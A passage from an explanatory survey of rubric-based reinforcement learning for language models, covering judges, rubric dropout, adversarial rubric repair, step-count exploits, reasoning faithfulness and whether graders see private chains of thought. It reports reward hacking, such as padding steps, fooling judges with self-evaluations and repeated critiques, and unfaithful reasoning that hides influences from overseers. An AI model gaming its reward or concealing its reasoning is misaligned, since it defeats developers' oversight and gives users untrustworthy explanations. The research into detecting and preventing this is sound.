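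Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria of this kind or giving them more weight, but didn't test either. They mention that *AdvancedIF* reports policies writing long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge, and proposes criteria against it. The nearest measurement is from step grading in mathematics. Xie and colleagues found that grading only for forbidden errors improved accuracy about as much as grading only for required steps, but they didn't measure resistance to exploitation.

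Adding prohibitions to a rubric may not be enough if they carry little weight. In the medical rubrics, prohibitions made up 5.0% of the weight, and the share of them that the policy obeyed fell from 59.4% to 53.0% during training.

### A stronger judge outside training

Grading every rollout with a strong judge is expensive. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at more than 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini. A developer can instead train with the cheap judge, check the policy occasionally with the strong one, and stop training when the strong judge's score peaks.

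The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude score it separately every 20 training steps. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the score from Claude fell from a peak of 67.5% to an average of 50.4%. Stopping at the peak would have avoided these losses of 3 and 17 points. If Claude were too strict by a constant amount, that couldn't explain the rise and fall, but errors that changed with the policy's style could.

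Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs fewer resources, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its context, and a program calculates how much the policy's probability for the same words drops when the rubric is removed. A smaller gap suggests that the policy has learned to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score.

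Neither signal reveals a quality that the rubric leaves out. In the runs with the strong judge, the panel's rubric scores and the gap both kept improving until near the end of training, but without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained policy. Checking against other benchmarks, as Yang, Guo and colleagues did, helps only if those benchmarks' rubrics cover what the training rubrics omit.

### Rubric Dropout and Block Dropout

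Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as overfitting to one fixed rubric. Rubric Dropout, released in August 2026, counters this by removing a random part of each rubric at every training step. A template that always satisfies the "well organised" criterion earns nothing for it when that criterion is removed. The method scores all rollouts for the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

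Before GRPO's normalisation, dropout shrinks a response's expected advantage by a constant factor, but how much the advantage varies depends on how the response's lead is spread across criteria. Suppose one response leads its group on a single criterion worth 4 points, and another leads by the same margin on each of four criteria worth 1 point. Their leads are equal under the full rubric, but with dropout the first lead has four times the variance of the second (4² compared with 4 × 1²). The policy therefore gets a less reliable signal from a trick that satisfies one criterion than from broad improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation of their results.

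The table gives Claude's scores for Qwen3-8B. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but didn't stop it. The policy trained on full rubrics was better at its peak than either dropout policy was late in training, so stopping at the right time matters more than dropout. Dropout is most useful when a developer can't check the policy often with a strong judge. Removing half the criteria didn't help the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on HealthBench-Hard, and removing 60% made the 8-billion-parameter model slightly worse than it was without dropout. All of these results come from one run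 per setting.

Two criteria may reward nearly the same behaviour. If each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time, and otherwise the policy can still earn credit for that behaviour. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a whole. It improved Claude's scores further at every model size and in both fields. In a separate analysis of logged verdicts, grouping cut the average correlation between a removed criterion and its closest remaining match from 0.41 to 0.07. But that analysis grouped criteria by the judge's verdicts, whereas training grouped them by wording, so it shows only what ideal grouping might achieve.

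Neither method adds a missing criterion or corrects the judge. According to Claude, GPT-4o-mini still wrongly passed 37.2% of the HealthBench-Hard criteria when half the criteria were removed during training, compared with 40.4% without dropout.

### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for omissions in rubrics before training begins. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the response gets full marks.

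RubricArmor, a method released in October 2026, has a language model deliberately write flawed responses that try to satisfy a rubric. An attack succeeds if the response meets every criterion and a separate quality check confirms a serious flaw. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the flawed response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria remain intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and ends early if three consecutive rounds produce no revision.

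The researchers tested how accurately the rubrics identified the better response in pairs where it was already known. Accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question, 77.1% after RubricArmor's repairs, and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker described possible flaws without writing a response, accuracy was 71.7%, so most of the gain depended on concrete examples to repair against. The repairs barely lengthened the rubrics, with the average on one benchmark rising from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

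In training, RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three policies. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general responses, Qwen2.5-3B had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.3% when trained with repaired rubrics and 18.2% when trained with the direct ones. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the figures were 42.4% and 41.7%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call these results indirect evidence about reward hacking, because they show better final policies but not whether rewards and quality diverged during training.

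The same language model wrote the rubrics, attacked them, checked the flaws and made the repairs, so any flaw it can't detect will remain after every round. The policy may also discover tricks that the attacker never tried. Developers could keep revising the rubric as the policy changes, but Shan and Shao warn that this can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift. Even if a repair were perfect, the training judge could still misapply the new criteria.

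### Exploits based on the number of steps

The experiments so far in this section, except the one by Xie and colleagues, graded whole responses. When each step is graded, a policy can also raise its score by changing how many steps it writes. The table compares three ways of combining step scores if a grader gives each sound step 0.9 and each false step 0.1.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Lowest |
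|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Three sound steps and one false step | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| The same, plus six trivial true steps | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.1 |

Padding the flawed solution with sound steps gives it a clearly higher score than its rival when the step scores are added, and hides most of the error when they are averaged. Splitting one sound step into several has the same effect. Neither change affects the result when the solution is graded by its lowest step score.

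In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters with a process reward model that had learned from PRM800K's human labels, without a rubric. When they credited each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, the policy learned to write high-scoring preliminary "thinking" steps instead of solving the problem. Training collapsed almost immediately.

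Their remedy, PURE, finds the lowest-scoring step, gives its score to that step and every earlier one, and gives later steps nothing. A policy trained this way matched one rewarded for correct answers in about 30% as many training steps. The best version, which also used answer-based rewards for a tenth of the data, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. But the researchers also saw policies write only one step or none. Using the lowest score could encourage this because a shorter solution has fewer steps that could score badly. Some runs later collapsed within five updates because the answer checker had accepted long, repetitive responses as correct.

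Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested a reward that includes an average:

reward = 0.4 × share of steps judged correct + 0.6 × overall verdict

A solution with a failing verdict and three correct steps out of four gets 0.30. Adding six trivial true steps raises this to 0.36, enough for a better advantage than other failed solutions. Rahman and colleagues report that policies exploited their process rewards. For their main result, they used only the overall verdict as the reward and reached 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on correct answers. Extra steps do not increase this reward unless they change the verdict.

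A rubric can remove the incentive to pad. The step-wise method from Xie and colleagues has a fixed list of criteria, so a trivial step that meets none of them gets no reward. The policy then has an incentive to use fewer steps instead. Without normalisation across rollouts, their policy put all its reasoning under one heading. This is the clearest measured case of this kind with an actual rubric. Padding can increase the reward again if a criterion applies to each step separately, such as "this step is valid". One model's solutions to the logic puzzles described earlier grew longer when the reward didn't require new deductions.

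Agents can pad their work with extra actions to earn more reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a web agent that earns a reward for each step and keeps filling in fields without ever submitting the form. Rewarding steps only after a successful submission fixes this but gives a new agent no signal, because all its early attempts fail. The guide recommends applying safety penalties on every attempt, rewarding progress by checking the state of the page, and giving efficiency bonuses only after the agent reaches the goal.

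*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related case that involves critiques instead of solution steps. The researchers rewarded a model for matching critiques written by people. When the reward was the share of human critiques it matched, the model wrote far too many critiques, and its benchmark results fell. The researchers then switched to an F1 score, which also penalises unmatched critiques. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, so the researchers told the grader to check for repetition first.

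A similar check could catch a policy that repeats steps, but not one that splits a calculation into many small, distinct steps. Rubric Dropout might make such splitting less reliable, but it could also leave a step ungraded whenever its only criterion is missing.

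## What a grade on written reasoning leaves unknown

A rubric grades written reasoning, which may not be what produced the answer. Yuan and colleagues found that a small model's most likely answers often included the right one before it had written any reasoning, so a neat derivation could have led to the answer or been added to fit it. Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers can't easily interpret a model's internal reasoning, so they usually look for inconsistent behaviour instead.

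For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the stated reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. In the chest-pain case, response Y advises against nitroglycerin and gives the man's use of sildenafil as the reason. A doctor can check that reason against the medication list, and the advice protects the patient however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters when someone uses the stated reason to predict what the model will do next. If the model advises every patient against nitroglycerin, its remark about sildenafil is true but doesn't help predict its advice to the next patient.

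### What the studies measure

In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang et al., 2025), two experts labelled 1,183 responses from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The experts couldn't observe the models' internal reasoning, so they looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as skipped steps or an argument built to justify an answer already chosen. They labelled 389 responses unfaithful, including 185 of the 790 with correct answers.

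The experts agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. But they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle, which raises agreement. Even if they agreed perfectly about the text, they could be wrong about the model. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step, and a model may leave a step out of its written reasoning because it did the step internally or because it never did it. A muddled argument can also be an accurate record of muddled reasoning. Shen and colleagues make this point, yet 58% of the cases they count as unfaithful are chains with gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps.

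The study also compared 11 ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning. A judge model that read the whole response had an average F1 of about 62 out of 100 across the four models and four datasets. A method that inserted mistakes into the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed averaged about 45. This comparison favors the judge, because the labels also came from reading the text. Where the second method disagrees with the labels, the labels could be wrong.

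*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested judges on errors whose location was known. It used 450 solutions from PRM800K in which human labellers had rated every step positive. In each solution, a language model replaced one middle step with a plausible version that didn't follow from the earlier ones. Each judge first assessed a single step given the steps before it, then searched a whole solution for the error. The table gives percentages.

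| Judge | Rejected the altered step | Rejected the original step | Found the altered step in the whole solution | Reported an error in an intact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 11.4 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 55.8 | 49.3 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 10.4 | 68.0 | 40.4 |

The judges were fairly good at assessing a single step but poor at finding the faulty step in a solution, and they reported errors in about half of the intact solutions. They also scored incomplete solutions generously, giving average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4 after the researchers deleted 70% of the middle steps. GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it could see what was missing, though a model's score is not a very reliable reference. These judges date from 2025, and each task used only one prompt, so newer models or better prompts might improve the results.

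The results are relevant to step-level rubrics, which depend on identifying which step is wrong, but not to faithfulness in the sense used here. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the benchmark's "causal" errors are steps that don't follow from earlier text. The researchers edited the steps to create the altered versions, so those versions were never part of the reasoning behind any answer.

Some studies test more directly whether written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer. Researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model's answer moves towards it. If it does and the reasoning cites only other grounds, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer. Mittal and Arike cite Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) among studies of such failures in recent models. These tests can reveal an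 omission, but a response that mentions the hint may still be unfaithful in other respects.

Models that reason at length before answering seem to report their reasoning more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found three of them substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but the study used only one set of exam questions and only hints that invite the model to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also found such models more faithful, though not entirely so.

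### Changing one finding

A more useful test of clinical reasoning is to change one finding in a case and see whether the stated reasons and the conclusion change together. Jiang and colleagues say that their scores aren't evidence of a model's internal reasoning, and they recommend a separate experiment of this kind.

The original response advised against nitroglycerin. Suppose a tester replaces sildenafil on the man's medication list with atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and changes nothing else. His blood pressure is normal, so nothing in the new version rules out nitroglycerin.

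| New advice | Reasons given | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Give nitroglycerin | Cited sildenafil before, and now notes that no drug on the list conflicts | Sildenafil affected both the advice and the reasons |
| Give nitroglycerin | Didn't mention sildenafil in either version | Sildenafil affected the advice, but the explanation left it out |
| Avoid nitroglycerin | Cited sildenafil before, and now cites low blood pressure | The model finds reasons to fit advice it would give anyway |
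| Avoid nitroglycerin | Cites sildenafil in both versions | The model isn't using the current medication list |

A rubric applied only to the original case could give full marks to three of these four models. It would mark down only the one that never mentioned sildenafil.

One pair of responses isn't enough, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the model advised against nitroglycerin in 19 of 20 runs with sildenafil on the list and in 2 of 20 without it, sildenafil would clearly be affecting the advice. With 18 of 20 instead of 2, it would have almost no effect, however convincingly the responses cited it. As with planted errors, the tester also needs to compare the result with a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different occupation. The finding being tested must also be one that should change the conclusion. If the man also had dangerously low blood pressure, avoiding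 nitroglycerin would be right with or without sildenafil on the list.

Asking the model whether it would have changed its advice cannot replace running the second case. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues in which models often mispredicted how changing a prompt would affect their own outputs.

Even with a perfect result, sildenafil could have influenced the advice directly and also prompted the sentence about it, without that sentence affecting the advice. To test whether the sentence had an effect, a researcher has to edit the reasoning and let the model continue from there. *Lie to Me* describes an experiment that cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it.

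In the chest-pain case, the tester could change the model's reasoning to state that the man takes no other drugs. If the model then recommends nitroglycerin, the written reasoning has some influence on its answer. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or checked the medication list and noticed the mistake. Shen and colleagues found that inserting mistakes worked best in mathematics, where answers depend closely on each step, and less well on questions about facts. The method may be difficult to apply to diagnosis, where several findings often support the same conclusion.

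According to *Lie to Me*, faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A developer would therefore have to repeat these tests on the kinds of cases the model will handle. The reduced versions of cases in CLExEval could provide some of the test material.

### Private reasoning and shown explanations

Many current models write two pieces of reasoning. OpenAI says its o-series models can produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer, and the answer may also contain an explanation for the user. OpenAI's 2024 *o1 system card* describes a third text, a summary of the chain that ChatGPT displays.

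A model's private chain of thought can differ from the explanation it shows. Suppose a note in the man's file records that the referring doctor suspects a heart attack. The model might rely on that opinion in its private chain, then write an explanation that cites only the pressing pain and the pain in his arm. Grading that explanation with a rubric would reward the clinical argument and miss the model's reliance on the doctor's opinion. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between the private chain and the explanation in open-weight models, and *Lie to Me* cites a study suggesting that the private chain may be more faithful. Reading it should therefore help an overseer, though it can also be incomplete.

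The main rubric-training studies mostly grade a single text that serves as both the model's working and its explanation to the user. The models trained by Gunjal and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues don't ordinarily write a separate private chain, so the grader saw the same working that a user would. Xie and colleagues graded solutions laid out under numbered headings, which a user could also read. *FaithMed* comes closer to grading private reasoning, because its judge grades the turns in which the policy reasons before each search. None of these results shows what happens when a developer rewards the explanation and leaves a private chain ungraded.

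### Whether to reward the private chain

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues gave the main argument for rewarding the reasoning itself, which is that training then favors reasoning people can endorse. They didn't train a policy to test this. Looping later dropped under step-wise rewards, which gives the argument some support, at least for readable reasoning.

The argument against such pressure is that it can make the chain less informative to the people overseeing the model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls the ability to monitor these chains promising but possibly fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Its endorsers include researchers from Anthropic, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, but the paper presents its authors' personal views and doesn't commit any company.

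OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. As The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines include keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning away from automated graders, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. The drawback is that, under the same guidelines, graders should also penalise attempts to exploit the training environment, and they would have to recognise an exploit from the model's actions and output alone.

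Companies have sometimes accidentally let graders see a model's private chain of thought. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's discovery that this had happened during the training of some of its recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts in the relevant part of training. Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing chains of thought in 8% of the training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Both cases count as accidents, which suggests that the two companies have similar policies of keeping private chains of thought from graders, although Anthropic's may differ in its details.

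OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards, and its measure of how well monitors can use the chain stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely, but cautioned that these checks could miss changes in things the models rarely mention, and that frontier training runs are so large that even weak pressure could matter. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

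The two arguments value the text for different reasons. Someone who wants a correct proof or a clear clinical explanation has to grade the text because it is the product. Someone watching for misconduct wants the private chain of thought as evidence, and its value depends on the model not having learned to write it for a grader. This evidence matters little for a small model that solves algebra problems. But for an agent with access to tools, it seems unwise to give it up for an uncertain gain, particularly since the gains from rubric training come mostly from small models with no separate chain to protect.

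### Grading only the explanation

A developer could try to satisfy both sides by applying the rubric to the explanation users see and hiding the private chain of thought from the grader. Users would get better explanations, and overseers would still have a chain of thought that no grader had scored.

Under basic GRPO, the explanation's score also affects the private chain of thought. Suppose two rollouts reach the same diagnosis. One has a careless private chain and a polished explanation that scores 0.9, while the other has a careful chain and a terse explanation that scores 0.5. If these are the only two in the group, their advantages are +1 and −1, so the update makes the careless chain more likely and the careful one less likely.

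Training could instead apply the rubric's advantage only to the explanation and train the private chain of thought only on the outcome reward, much as step-wise methods give different steps different advantages. This removes the rubric's direct pressure on the chain but doesn't fully isolate it, because the same parameters produce both texts. Redwood Research notes that training on outputs has also been observed to affect chains of thought, and thinks this effect could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

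The compromise also doesn't discourage an unsound private chain that reaches the right answer. It can't reward an explanation for matching the chain, because a grader would have to read the chain to check. A developer could compare the explanation with the chain outside training, as long as the results didn't affect the reward. The changed-evidence test doesn't require access to the private chain, so a hospital could run it on a model whose developer hides the chain.
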